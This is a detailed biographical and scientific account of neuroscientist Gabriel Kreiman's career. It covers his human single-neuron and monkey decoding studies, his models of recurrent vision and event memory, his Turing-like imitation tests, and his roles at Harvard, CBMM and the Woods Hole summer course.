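# Gabriel Kreiman's career: Caltech, MIT, Harvard Medical School and Engramme

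## Training at Caltech and MIT

Gabriel Kreiman is an Argentine-American neuroscientist who records the activity of single brain cells, mostly in human patients, and builds computer models of vision and memory. He earned a degree in physical chemistry at the University of Buenos Aires in 1996 and a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2002, under the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He was then a postdoctoral researcher with Tomaso Poggio at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his best-known paper from there appeared in 2005. After MIT he ran a laboratory at Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital and became an associate director of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), a research centre that Poggio directed from MIT. In 2025 he left Harvard to run Engramme, a company whose software retrieves items from a person's digital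 records. CBMM's online biography, *Gabriel Kreiman*, which gives the Buenos Aires and Caltech dates, still lists him as a Harvard professor.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In single-neuron recording, a fine electrode close to a cell can detect its spikes one by one. Kreiman mostly looked for selectivity, a neuron's tendency to respond to some stimuli and not others, and invariance, a response that stays the same when an object changes position, size or appearance. These two properties are in tension. To identify faces, a brain has to distinguish two people who look nearly alike, but also recognise two photographs as showing the same person even when almost none of their pixels match.

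Kreiman's early work involved two brain regions. The medial temporal lobe, deep in the brain, includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is central to memory. The inferior temporal cortex is the last mainly visual stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects, and it sends signals to the medial temporal lobe.

### From electric fish to patients

Kreiman did his master's degree at Caltech with Koch and the biologist Walter Metzner, according to Kreiman Lab's *Previous Affiliations*. His doctoral thesis, *On the neuronal activity in the human brain during visual recognition* (2002), cites his 2000 paper on the sensory nerve fibres of a weakly electric fish, which presumably came out of that collaboration.

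Kreiman came to human recordings by accident. At a meeting of an animal laboratory, a postdoc mentioned a 1997 paper by Itzhak Fried, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Kreiman's English was still shaky, and he thought the species was some strange animal until he looked at the paper and saw that "it was indeed Homo sapiens," as he wrote in a footnote.

Epilepsy treatment makes such research possible. Drugs fail in roughly a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where seizures start. When scans and scalp recordings disagree about where that is, the surgeon implants depth electrodes, probes that stay in the brain for a week or more until enough seizures have occurred to locate the source. Fried threaded up to eight wires, each 40 micrometres thick, through every probe so that their tips stuck out a few millimetres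 beyond its end. Doctors used the wide contacts on the probe to locate the seizures, while the thin wires picked up spikes. The patients had little else to do and could agree to look at pictures during the recordings.

*Can a Single Cell Recognize Your Face?* (Horgan, 2005), a reporter's account from Fried's ward, dates the programme to 1992 and Koch's involvement to 1998. Fried performed the surgery and helped design the experiments. Koch supervised, and the guiding question, which he and Francis Crick had posed, was which neurons' activity accompanies conscious experience. Kreiman ran tests at the bedside, sorted the spikes and analysed the data. For the chapter on sleep, he worked on data that UCLA researchers Rick Staba and Charles Wilson had recorded.

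The bedside work was slow. Animal physiologists can move an electrode until it picks up a cell, but researchers may not do that in a patient, so a wire recorded a neuron only if it happened to lie near one. By Kreiman's count, about one in seven did. Each patient had some 70 wires, the equipment could record from only 15 at a time, and there were fewer than eight patients a year. One wire could also pick up several cells at once, which he had to separate by the shape of their spikes. His thesis, which he defended on 29 August 2001, covered more than a thousand neurons from 36 patients.

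### Categories, imagined pictures and suppressed ones

In the basic experiment, a patient saw pictures for one second each and pressed a button to report whether each showed a human face. The task was deliberately easy and was meant to keep patients looking at the pictures. In most sessions the pictures came from nine groups, among them animals, cars, food, household objects, houses and scenes, famous people and abstract patterns. Kreiman chose the groups before he looked at any neural data. He started counting each neuron's spikes 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, because the signal takes about that long to arrive, and stopped at 1,000 milliseconds.

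He then set four conditions for calling a cell category-selective. Its spike counts had to vary more between groups of pictures than within them. Its response to one group had to differ from both its baseline and its response to the other groups. It also had to respond about equally to the different pictures within that group, because otherwise a cell that fired strongly for one photograph of one animal could be classed as an "animal cell".

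Of the 1,044 neurons that Kreiman tested this way in 22 patients, more than 900 lay in the medial temporal lobe, and 12 per cent of those were selective for one or a few categories. In an earlier batch of 427 cells, which the group published in 2000, 14 per cent were selective. One cell in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, fired for every animal picture he showed and for nothing else. Some cells in a sample this large will look selective by chance, so Kreiman simulated random firing at each cell's own rate. The medial temporal result was well above chance, but he could not rule chance out in the frontal lobe.

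Other cells responded to individual pictures. The famous one, in a patient's amygdala, fired for three images out of more than fifty, all of Bill Clinton: a black-and-white drawing of him laughing, a colour portrait, and a group photograph, included by mistake, in which his face was small and in profile. It did not fire for pictures of George Bush senior, Washington or Kennedy. This strong invariance recalls the old idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron reserved for one person. But if the brain had only one neuron for Clinton, researchers testing a few dozen cells on a few dozen pictures would almost never find it. Either many cells respond to Clinton, or this cell also responds to things it was not tested on, or both. Kreiman wrote that he did not know whether a similar cell, which fired only for Curly of the Three Stooges, would also respond to a picture of Jupiter.

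The second result came from asking patients to imagine pictures. According to Science News' *Brain sets sights on mind's eye*, a patient looked at two images, closed both eyes and then pictured whichever one the experimenters named. Fried, Kreiman and Koch (2000), in *Imagery Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded 276 neurons in nine patients. Twenty-two of them, or 8 per cent, changed their firing according to what the patient was imagining. Sixteen of the 22 were also selective when the patient actually looked at pictures, and 14 of those 16 had the same selectivity in both cases. Reports usually quote this last proportion, 88 per cent, but the 16 neurons were only about one in twenty of those recorded.

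Still, closed eyes leave no image on the retina, so the signal driving those 14 cells came from inside the brain. Caltech's *Human brain employs the same neurons in seeing an object* presented the finding as evidence in a long debate over whether imagining uses the same neural machinery as seeing. Cells in a memory region cannot quite settle that debate, because they might register which item a person has in mind without representing how it looks. Newer recordings from a more visual area, the human ventral temporal cortex, help. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses work by Wadia and colleagues, who found that a substantial subset of object-tuned neurons there kept the same tuning in seeing and imagining.

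For the third result, Kreiman used an illusion called flash suppression. The experimenter shows a picture to one eye for a second, then flashes a different picture to the other eye while the first stays in place. The person sees only the new picture, although light from the old one still reaches the retina. If the experimenter swaps the order, the person sees the other picture instead. A neuron that only relays what reaches the eyes should respond the same way in both cases.

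Kreiman, Fried and Koch (2002), in *Single-neuron correlates of subjective vision in the human medial temporal lobe*, tested 428 neurons in 14 patients. The Clinton cell shows the pattern. It idled at 2.8 spikes per second, rose to 15.1 when Clinton appeared alone in one eye, and reached 9.2 when Clinton was the newly flashed picture. With Clinton still in front of one eye but suppressed by a pattern in the other, its firing did not differ reliably from baseline. Fifty-one cells were selective and had enough trials to analyse:

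| Type of selective cell | Tested in flash suppression | Followed the percept |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for a category | 33 | 23 |
| Selective for individual pictures | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 51 | 35 |

None of the 51 cells fired for a picture the patient could not see. The 16 cells that did not follow the percept were silent during the flash in either order, so they did not follow the image on the retina either. Their responses had already been weak, and more trials might have shown that some of them did follow the percept.

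The count of zero has held up less well than the count of 35. Some pictures were repeated as few as four times, and a faint or late response could be missed in so little data. In *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,735 neurons, more than six times as many as Kreiman, and did find firing to pictures that people failed to see. This firing was later, weaker and more spread out in time than the response to seen pictures. So awareness does go with stronger firing in this region, as Kreiman found, but unseen pictures also produce some firing there.

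All three results share the limits of the method. Doctors placed the electrodes where they suspected seizures, so there is plenty of data from the medial temporal lobe and almost none from the visual areas at the back of the brain. A thousand cells is a tiny sample of about a hundred billion, and researchers cannot tell what type of neuron a wire in a living patient is recording. The possibility that epileptic brains are abnormal seems a less serious problem, because in the 2002 study 80 per cent of the cells lay outside the region where seizures began, and leaving out the rest would not have changed the outcome.

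It is harder to establish whether these cells help cause what a patient perceives. A cell that fires whenever a patient sees Clinton may help produce that experience, or it may belong to a system that stores the experience in memory after other areas have produced it. Kreiman and his colleagues thought it plausible that the signal passes from the inferior temporal cortex to the medial temporal lobe for memory storage. The experiments could not distinguish these possibilities because none of them changed a cell's activity to see whether perception changed with it.

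### Reading objects out of monkey cortex

There is no sign that Kreiman held another job between Caltech and MIT. The Kreiman Lab page adds only an affiliation with UCLA's neurosurgery division. That affiliation already appears beside Caltech on the 2002 paper, so it dates from the patient recordings. However, the page gives no dates and might not include a short post.

At MIT he held a Whiteman fellowship in the Center for Biological and Computational Learning, where Poggio worked on learning theory and computer models of vision. Kreiman's web page of the time, *Gabriel Kreiman, M.Sc., Ph.D*, lists his interests as how neurons encode visual percepts and how cells regulate their genes. He also continued his work with Koch and Fried, and co-authored *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). One cell in that study fired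 for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a caricature of her and the letters of her name (Caltech, 2005). Because the letters do not look like her face, the response must reflect something more abstract than appearance.

These patient studies mostly examined one cell at a time. In the main MIT project, Kreiman and his colleagues tested how well they could tell what an animal was looking at from the spikes of a few hundred neurons at once. Inferring a stimulus from neural activity with a statistical classifier is known as decoding. Kreiman shared first authorship of the resulting paper with Chou Hung, and the other two authors were Poggio and the MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo.

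Hung, Kreiman and colleagues recorded from two macaques for *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2005). The monkeys held their gaze on a point where greyscale pictures appeared for 93 milliseconds each, followed by a blank of the same length. The pictures showed 77 objects in eight groups: toys, food, human faces, monkey faces, hands and body parts, vehicles, white boxes, and cats and dogs. The monkeys saw each object at least ten times. The team recorded "multi-unit" activity, the pooled spikes of several neurons near the electrode tip, at 364 sites, one after another over many sessions.

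A toy case with two neurons shows how the decoding works. Suppose neuron A typically fires 4 spikes for a face and 2 for a toy, while neuron B fires 1 for a face and 3 for a toy. Give A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −1, and subtract a constant of 1:

score = A − B − 1

A typical face scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and a typical toy scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the rule is to answer "face" when the score is positive. In a new trial, A fires 3 spikes and B fires 1. A's count alone can't distinguish a face from a toy, because 3 is halfway between its two typical counts. The score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the answer is "face".

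The real classifier did the same with more numbers. It counted each site's spikes in four 50-millisecond bins, from 100 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so 256 sites produced 1,024 counts per trial. A learning algorithm set the weights from 70 per cent of the repetitions, and the team tested the classifier on the remaining 30 per cent. The classifier computed a weighted sum for each possible answer and chose the answer with the highest sum.

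| Task | 100 sites | 256 sites | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 8 categories | 81% | 94% | 12.5% |
| Which of 77 objects | 49% | 72% | 1.3% |

Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites, which suggests that the information was spread over many cells. If a few grandmother cells had carried it, accuracy should have jumped whenever one of them entered the sample.

The timing surprised people more. The classifier got the category right 70 per cent of the time from a single 12.5-millisecond bin, about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Each site fired an average of 0.18 spikes in such a bin, so the classifier was using about 46 spikes across 256 sites, and most sites recorded no spikes. Signals must cross at least eight synapses between the retina and this part of the cortex. That seems to leave little time for processing through recurrent connections, the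 links within a stage or back to earlier stages that let a network process its own output again.

To test invariance, the team used 71 further sites and showed the same objects at half size, at double size, and shifted two or four degrees to the side. When they trained the classifier on one size and position and tested it on the others, accuracy fell by less than ten per cent. The monkeys had seen these objects thousands of times and might have learned each one at each size, so Hung and colleagues also showed them new objects. They found the same degree of invariance in individual sites, but this comparison used only 13 sites, which makes it the part of the paper with the least evidence. The team also tested a computer model of the visual pathway and found this invariance in its late units but not in its early ones. *Latency, duration and codes for objects in inferior temporal cortex*, a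 set of lecture slides by Kreiman, Hung and colleagues, places the decoding results next to that model, which came from Poggio's group.

Successful decoding shows more than that the information is present in the inferior temporal cortex. The information is also in the retina, or the monkey could not see the object, but no single weighted sum of retinal signals could identify a "face" or "vehicle" wherever the object happened to be. In the inferior temporal cortex, one weighted sum per answer is enough, and a neuron further along could in principle compute such a sum from its inputs. The figures are also a lower bound, since a better classifier or simultaneous recordings from the cells might raise them.

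Hung and colleagues stated that their results did not show that the brain uses these codes, or only these neurons. The experimenters supplied the labels, and an algorithm found the weights. Nobody showed that any real neuron has similar weights, or that the monkeys would have misjudged an object if these cells had stopped firing. A smaller concern is that the team did not equalise the pictures' brightness or contrast, and simple properties like these partly reveal an object's category.

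The monkeys also saw one object at a time, on a blank screen. *Object decoding with attention in inferior temporal cortex* describes a later experiment with about 200 neurons, in which monkeys saw three objects at once. The information about each object was much poorer than when it appeared alone, until the monkey turned its attention to one of them.

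## The laboratory at Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital

Kreiman opened his own laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School, in about 2007. The year comes from a single account, but it fits with a fellowship for early-career neuroscientists that he won from the Klingenstein Fund in 2007. His online Harvard and hospital profiles do not give a starting date or the dates of his early promotions. Harvard Medical School's *2018-2019 Recently Appointed Professors* lists him among those who became full professors between 14 May and 31 October 2018.

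Kreiman was a professor of ophthalmology, although Harvard's Mind, Brain and Behavior initiative also calls him a professor of neurology. An older version of Harvard Medical School's *Gabriel Kreiman, PhD, MSc* lists him as a member of Harvard's doctoral programmes in neuroscience and biophysics; the current version lists him as former faculty. His main awards in these years were the US National Institutes of Health's New Innovator Award (2009), a National Science Foundation CAREER award (2010), the Lighthouse Guild's Pisart Award for vision research (2015) and a McKnight Foundation award for work on memory (2017).

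Kreiman's laboratory built computer models, and at Boston Children's Hospital it could also work with patients who had electrodes in their brains. Joseph Madsen, a neurosurgeon there, operated on young people with drug-resistant epilepsy and worked with Kreiman on recordings from them. Stan Anderson, a neurosurgeon at Johns Hopkins, also contributed patients. Most of the electrodes recorded field potentials, the pooled electrical signal of many thousands of neurons, because they were too large to pick up single spikes. This measure was much less precise than the one Kreiman had used at Caltech, but the electrodes covered parts of the visual cortex that his Caltech recordings had almost entirely missed.

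In 2009, Kreiman, Madsen and two colleagues reported recordings from 912 electrodes in 11 patients. They could decode the category of a pictured object about 100 milliseconds after it appeared, even when the object was rotated or changed size. This matched Kreiman's 2005 findings in monkeys and fitted the view that recognition is mostly feedforward, with signals passing once through a series of stages. His next major project examined pictures that seemed to require more than one pass.

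### Recognising partly hidden objects

People can recognise a cat behind a fence from a few patches of fur. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2018), Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues asked whether this ability depends on recurrent connections. These are plentiful. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, one or more other connections run alongside every feedforward connection in this part of the visual system.

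In the behavioural test, volunteers saw pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruit and vehicles through small, scattered, soft-edged windows. Each picture appeared for 25 to 150 milliseconds, and the volunteer then picked one of the five categories, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Volunteers still recognised the objects well when less than 15 per cent of each was visible. On other trials, visual noise immediately replaced the picture, and volunteers became much worse at recognising the partial objects.

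This second condition is called backward masking. The usual reasoning is that the first sweep of signals from the picture has already moved on when the noise arrives, so the noise should not disrupt a purely feedforward process. It should disrupt signals that return to an earlier stage, because that stage is already processing the noise. Masking impairs recognition of whole objects much less than partial ones, which suggests that partial objects need extra processing time.

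The recordings support the same conclusion. In a 2014 study in *Neuron*, Tang, Madsen, Anderson, Kreiman and others examined 113 electrodes that responded selectively to certain objects. The signals stayed selective when only 9 to 25 per cent of an object was visible, but they emerged about 100 milliseconds later than for whole objects. The delay was longest in the higher visual areas, and differences in contrast or signal strength did not explain it. In the 2018 paper, masking impaired recognition more for pictures with longer neural delays. Slow signals could have many causes, but few of them would also explain why masking affected those pictures more.

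The third part of the study was a computer model. The team began with AlexNet, a 2012 feedforward network that set off the deep learning boom, and found that it recognized partial objects poorly. They then added recurrent connections, in the form of a Hopfield network, among the units of one of its upper layers.

A toy version has four units, each of which is either +1 or −1. Suppose the network has to store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) for "cat". The weight between two units is +1 if they have the same value in that pattern and −1 if they differ. Now a half-hidden cat produces (+1, +1, −1, +1), with the last unit wrong. That unit adds up what it receives from the other three:

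(−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3

The sum is negative, so the unit switches to −1 and the pattern is complete. Further rounds change nothing. A stored pattern is called an attractor because nearby states move towards it and stay there. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), an earlier manuscript on the same problem, had predicted that a model of this type would have to finish within 200 to 300 milliseconds to match people.

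The recurrent version recovered much of the lost performance, even though the team had set its weights using only whole objects. Schrimpf (2018), the paper's second author, wrote on his website, "Feed-forward alone doesn't seem to cut it, but attractor dynamics help".

That statement no longer holds for artificial networks. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, trained 23 network designs to name both items of clothing in pictures where one covered 50 to 75 per cent of the other. With the same number of layers, recurrent networks beat feedforward ones. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers, which detect the same local features all over an image, beat most of the recurrent networks and came close to the best.

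Performance depended on "computational depth", roughly the number of processing steps between input and answer. In a feedforward network this is the number of layers. In a recurrent network it is the number of layers plus the number of times the network runs, so five layers run ten times have a depth of about 15. Running the recurrent networks for longer improved their performance without adding parameters. AlexNet has only eight layers and was trained on almost no images of deliberately hidden objects, so its failure was weak evidence of what feedforward networks in general could do.

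This objection is weaker against the claim about brains. The visual cortex can't add twenty stages when a picture is difficult, but it can reuse the ones it has. Reuse would take extra time, and the recordings suggest that difficult pictures do take extra time. Tang and colleagues called their results a strong argument for the plausibility of recurrence, which is about right. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that delays and masking in general strongly suggest processing that extends over time, but don't prove that it is recurrent.

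In their study, only the recurrent networks used the identity of the object in front to work out which features of the object behind were missing or altered. A test on human volunteers gave results consistent with the same strategy. Kreiman's volunteers probably could not have relied on it much, because the main experiment had no recognisable object in front.

Better evidence that recurrence completes patterns requires changing the activity of neurons, which nobody could do in Madsen's patients. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* reports such an experiment in mice. The researchers found cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to illusory contours, which are edges that an animal infers from the surrounding shapes. When they activated those cells with light, the rest of the local population completed the pattern, even though the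 mouse was not being shown the illusion. This completion is simpler than recognising a half-hidden chair and happens at a much earlier stage of vision, but it is causal evidence that a cortical circuit can fill in a pattern from part of it.

### Boundaries between events

Kreiman also returned to single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, this time to study memory for films. His main partner was Ueli Rutishauser, a neuroscientist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, whose group records from patients there. Jie Zheng, then a postdoc with Kreiman, was first author on their best-known joint paper, *Neurons detect cognitive boundaries to structure episodic memories in humans* (2022).

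Experience is continuous, but people remember it as separate episodes. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons mark where one episode stops and the next begins. Twenty patients watched 90 short silent clips. Some clips had no cuts, some had a cut to another scene in the same film (a "soft boundary"), and some had a cut to a different film (a "hard boundary"). The patients then took two memory tests. In one, they saw single frames and reported whether they had seen them before. In the other, they saw two frames from the same clip and chose which came first.

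The team recorded nearly 600 neurons. About 7 per cent, which they called boundary cells, fired shortly after both soft and hard boundaries. Another 6 per cent or so, which they called event cells, fired only after hard boundaries.

Patients were better at recognising frames that had come soon after a boundary, but worse at ordering two frames when a hard boundary lay between them. When the recorded neurons' activity shifted more at a boundary, patients were more likely to recognise the frames later and less likely to get their order right. They also ordered frames better when the event cells' spikes kept in step with theta, a rhythm of a few cycles per second in the hippocampus and nearby areas. After a patient correctly recognised a frame, the neurons' activity returned to a state like the one that had followed the boundary. This happened after false recognitions too, so the return goes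 with a feeling of remembering, whether or not the memory is correct.

Film cuts have no equivalent in everyday life. A cut replaces the whole picture in an instant, so the cells could be reacting to a sudden visual change and have little to do with episodes. The design partly answers this objection, because event cells stayed quiet after soft boundaries, which also replace the whole picture. Boundary cells are harder to defend this way, since they fired for both kinds of cut. Better evidence would be boundary cells firing when, for example, a person walks through a door or finishes a meal, without a sudden change in the image.

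In a 2024 follow-up with 22 participants, Zheng, Rutishauser and Kreiman found that after boundaries some neurons fired earlier in each successive theta cycle, a pattern known as phase precession. They also found that the strength of this pattern carried information about later memory that firing rates alone did not.

Kreiman's group also tested, without electrodes, how much people remember from an hour of normal life. In *Minimal memory for details in real life events* (2018), volunteers walked set routes with a camera and an eye tracker. They later tried to tell short clips of their own walk from clips of someone else's, and scored only slightly above chance. So the episodes that boundaries help to create seem to keep very little detail.

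### Telling machine answers from human ones

Mengmi Zhang, whom CBMM lists among Kreiman's former postdocs, worked with him on models of where people look. Their 2018 model of visual search could find a target in a cluttered scene without any training on that type of object. The question of whether anyone could tell a model's humanlike eye movements from a person's led Zhang and Kreiman to a large study of imitation.

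The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge should question a hidden person and a hidden machine. Zhang and colleagues used six tasks. Three were linguistic: describing an image, giving the first word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The others were visual: naming the main colour of a picture, listing the objects in it, and looking around it. People and AI systems did each task, and judges decided whether a given response came from a human or a machine. By this measure, a machine's imitation is perfect if judges are right half the time.

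The first version, *Human or Machine? Turing Tests for Vision and Language* (2022), had 24 AI systems and 21,570 tests. The researchers kept enlarging the study before its publication in 2026. A revised manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports the following numbers:

| | 2022 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| People who did the tasks | 769 | 636 |
| AI systems | 24 | 37 |
| Human judges | 896 | 1,916 |
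| AI judges | 8 | 10 |
| Tests | 21,570 | 72,191 |

In both versions, the machines came close to passing as human in both vision and language. Simple classifiers the researchers trained as judges were better than people at spotting them, so the machine answers still contained statistical traces of their origin that human judges either did not notice or did not know how to use. The revised version adds that the systems with the best scores on standard performance measures were not reliably the best imitators. This makes sense, since people sometimes give odd answers when asked for the main colour of a picture, and a system that never does so may stand out.

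The main weakness of these tests is that the judges had little evidence. Turing's judge could choose the questions and follow up on a suspicious answer, whereas most of Zhang's judges saw only a caption, a word or a trace of eye movements. The conversation task is closer to the original, although the judges read a finished exchange and could not ask questions of their own. The paper does call its tests "Turing-like", and short fixed responses make it possible to run tens of thousands of trials and to compare vision with language. They also match a common situation online, where people see a comment or a caption and cannot question its author. But a high score is better evidence that a machine can produce one human-looking response than that it could withstand an hour of questions.

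### Images, predictions and genes

At Harvard Medical School, Kreiman worked with Margaret Livingstone, a neurobiologist who studies vision in monkeys, and Carlos Ponce, who began the project in Livingstone's laboratory. In Kreiman's Caltech experiments, a cell might have responded more strongly to something that the researchers had not shown it. To address this problem, Kreiman, Livingstone and Ponce used a neuron's firing to select the pictures, in work published in *Cell* in 2019.

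The method pairs an image generator with a genetic algorithm. The generator turns a list of numbers into an image. A monkey views a batch of these images while an electrode records from a site in the inferior temporal cortex. The algorithm keeps the lists whose images evoked the most spikes, then combines and slightly alters them to produce the next batch. After many rounds, the images drove some cells more strongly than natural photographs did. A few resembled faces or animals, but many were blends of shape, colour and texture with no name.

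A follow-up, *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), reported that such images did not look much like faces to human raters, even when they strongly activated "face neurons". A label like "face cell" may therefore reflect which pictures the experimenter chose more than what the cell responds to. The same doubt applies to the "animal cell" that Kreiman had recorded as a student, although that cell was in a region more closely tied to memory, where categories may matter more.

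With David Cox, then a Harvard neuroscientist, and the doctoral student William Lotter, Kreiman built PredNet, a recurrent network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video. Each layer predicts its own input and passes only the error upwards. The training data need no labels, because the next frame is the correct answer. In 2020 they reported that a trained PredNet reproduced several features of real visual neurons, such as a burst of activity when something unexpected appears, and was subject to some of the motion illusions that people experience. The resemblance is suggestive, but a network can behave like the brain in many ways without working by the same mechanism.

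Gene regulation was a second line of research for the laboratory, according to Boston Children's Hospital's profile of Kreiman, and continued an interest from his time at MIT. His main collaborator in this work was Michael Greenberg, a Harvard neurobiologist who studies how neural activity affects which genes neurons switch on. Their 2010 paper in *Nature* examined enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost the activity of genes that may lie some distance away. They identified about 12,000 enhancers in mouse neurons that respond to neural activity, and found that cells copy many of them into RNA. The amount of this RNA rose and fell with the activity of nearby genes. The study did not establish whether the RNA has a function or is a by-product of an active enhancer.

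Kreiman was also a principal investigator in the Cogitate consortium, which had supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agree in advance on what each theory predicted. The consortium tested 256 people with brain scans, magnetic recordings and implanted electrodes, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, which the data did not show. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, which was mostly missing.

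### Trenton Bricken and Stephen Casper

Two people on CBMM's list of Kreiman's advisees, Trenton Bricken and Stephen Casper, are now better known for work on AI safety. CBMM lists Casper as a former undergraduate and Bricken as a current graduate student, which is out of date.

Bricken's papers with Kreiman were about sparsity, meaning that only a small share of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) used an old mathematical model of memory to design a network that can learn new tasks without overwriting earlier ones. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Bricken, Kreiman and two colleagues found that training a network on noisy inputs pushes it towards sparse activity, even when the training doesn't explicitly require it.

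Bricken then joined the AI company Anthropic and was a lead author of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Bricken and his co-authors trained a second network to represent the activity of 512 units as a sparse combination of more than 4,000 "features", many of which had a recognisable meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal text. The method is clearly continuous with his doctoral work, but sparse coding was well established in neuroscience long before his doctoral work, and Kreiman had no part in the Anthropic paper.

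Casper's first paper with Kreiman, *Frivolous Units* (2019), was about why making a network wider doesn't usually make it worse. Part of the answer was that many of the extra units can be removed with little effect or duplicate other units. A later one, *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022), used an image generator to find patterns that make a classifier misclassify images. The patterns are visible and often recognisable, so a person can work out from them what false association the classifier has learned. The search was somewhat like the one Ponce and Livingstone ran on monkey neurons, but it used a classifier's output instead of a cell's spikes.

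By then Casper had moved to MIT for a doctorate with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of that second paper. He then led a long critical review (2023) of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He also led a 2024 paper arguing that outside auditors need access to the inner workings of AI systems as well as their outputs. Kreiman is not an author of either paper.

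## The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines and his teaching

While running his laboratory, Kreiman worked for CBMM, which set out to understand how brains produce intelligence and to reproduce it in machines. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the centre in September 2013, with $25 million for its first five years and Poggio as its head. According to MIT News' *Artificial-intelligence research revives its old ambitions*, it grew out of a smaller MIT programme that Poggio and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum had proposed after the provost asked the faculty for new ideas. Poggio thought AI needed to revive its early ambitions. Programs could interpret speech or win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but nobody knew how to build a machine as broadly intelligent as a person.

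The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *$25 million NSF grant to team including 6 CBS faculty* (2013) describes the partnership between MIT and Harvard as central to the project. Ten of the first 20 faculty members worked at MIT and five at Harvard. The others came from Cornell, Rockefeller, UCLA, Stanford and the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Industrial partners included Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. The research had four themes: how vision, language and movement work together, the neural circuits behind intelligence, how intelligence develops in children, and social intelligence. Poggio led work on a theory to support all four. Graduate students and postdocs were to have joint advisers, preferably from different research areas.

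Patrick Winston, the MIT computer scientist who coordinated the research, gave an example to show why vision and language belonged together. People describe both a man with a glass at his lips and a cat catching drops from a tap as drinking, although the two pictures look nothing alike. If the man holds the glass a few inches further out, he is making a toast. Winston argued that people label the story behind a picture.

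The NSF continued its support for a second five years, and the computer company Fujitsu added money for research and student fellowships (McHugh, 2018, *Fujitsu Laboratories and MIT's Center for Brains Minds and Machines Broaden Partnership*). The MIT Quest for Intelligence absorbed CBMM in the winter of 2021 (MIT Quest for Intelligence, 2022). The Quest is a wider MIT programme led by James DiCarlo, Kreiman's co-author on the 2005 monkey paper. By mid-2024 the centre was on a no-cost extension, which gives researchers more time to spend a grant but no new money (MIT Quest for Intelligence, 2024, *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2024*). The funding ended on 31 August 2025.

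### Associate director

Harvard OEB's *L. Mahadevan Named Associate Director of New Center* reports the appointment of the applied mathematician L. Mahadevan, the centre's first associate director from Harvard. Kreiman took part from early on. In a June 2014 lecture, he outlined the centre's work on neural circuits, including his own research on circuits in the human brain. Other researchers in this area studied face processing or used light to control neurons.

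It is unclear when Kreiman became associate director. A biography accompanying one of his talks, Lifeboat Foundation's *Gabriel Kreiman — Computational Confessions of the Human Brain* (2023), gave him the title in February 2023, but he may have held it for years by then. The biography also calls him a "thrust leader", meaning the head of a research theme, presumably neural circuits given his 2014 lecture. His CBMM profile also lists him as co-leader of a research module.

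Several web pages still list him as associate director, but the post can involve little work now that the centre has no funding. The MIT Quest for Intelligence writes about CBMM in the past tense. MIT BCS's *Directory* lists Kreiman as a research affiliate of MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, a separate position, but the entry gives his old hospital email address, so it could be out of date too.

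### The summer course at Woods Hole

Donors have kept CBMM's summer course running since the centre ended. The three-week course began in 2014 and takes place at the Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL) in Woods Hole, a village on the Massachusetts coast where scientists have taught summer courses since the nineteenth century. The 2022 course had 35 students, the same number as before the pandemic, according to the MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President 2022–2023* (2023).

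The course is for graduate students, postdocs and faculty members who already know one field well, such as neurobiology, physics or engineering, and need to learn another. The first week therefore consists largely of tutorials. MBL's *Brains, Minds and Machines Summer Course 2025* (2025) lists 13 of them between 5 and 8 August, on subjects that included signal processing, reinforcement learning and language models. Only one was an introduction to neuroscience. After that, students had much more time for research projects, as two days from the timetable show:

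| Time | Thursday 7 August | Tuesday 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15–10:30 | Kreiman, "The brain's operating system" | Margaret Livingstone, "Maps, maps, maps" (online) |
| 10:45–12:00 | Kreiman, continued | Project work |
| 1:30–2:45 | Tutorial: generating programs with language models | Project work |
| 3:00–4:15 | Tutorial: language and multimodal models | Project work |
| 4:30–5:45 | Tutorial: models of visual attention | Project work |
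| 8:00–9:00 pm | Jeff Lichtman on mapping the brain's wiring | Christof Koch on consciousness in brains and machines (online) |

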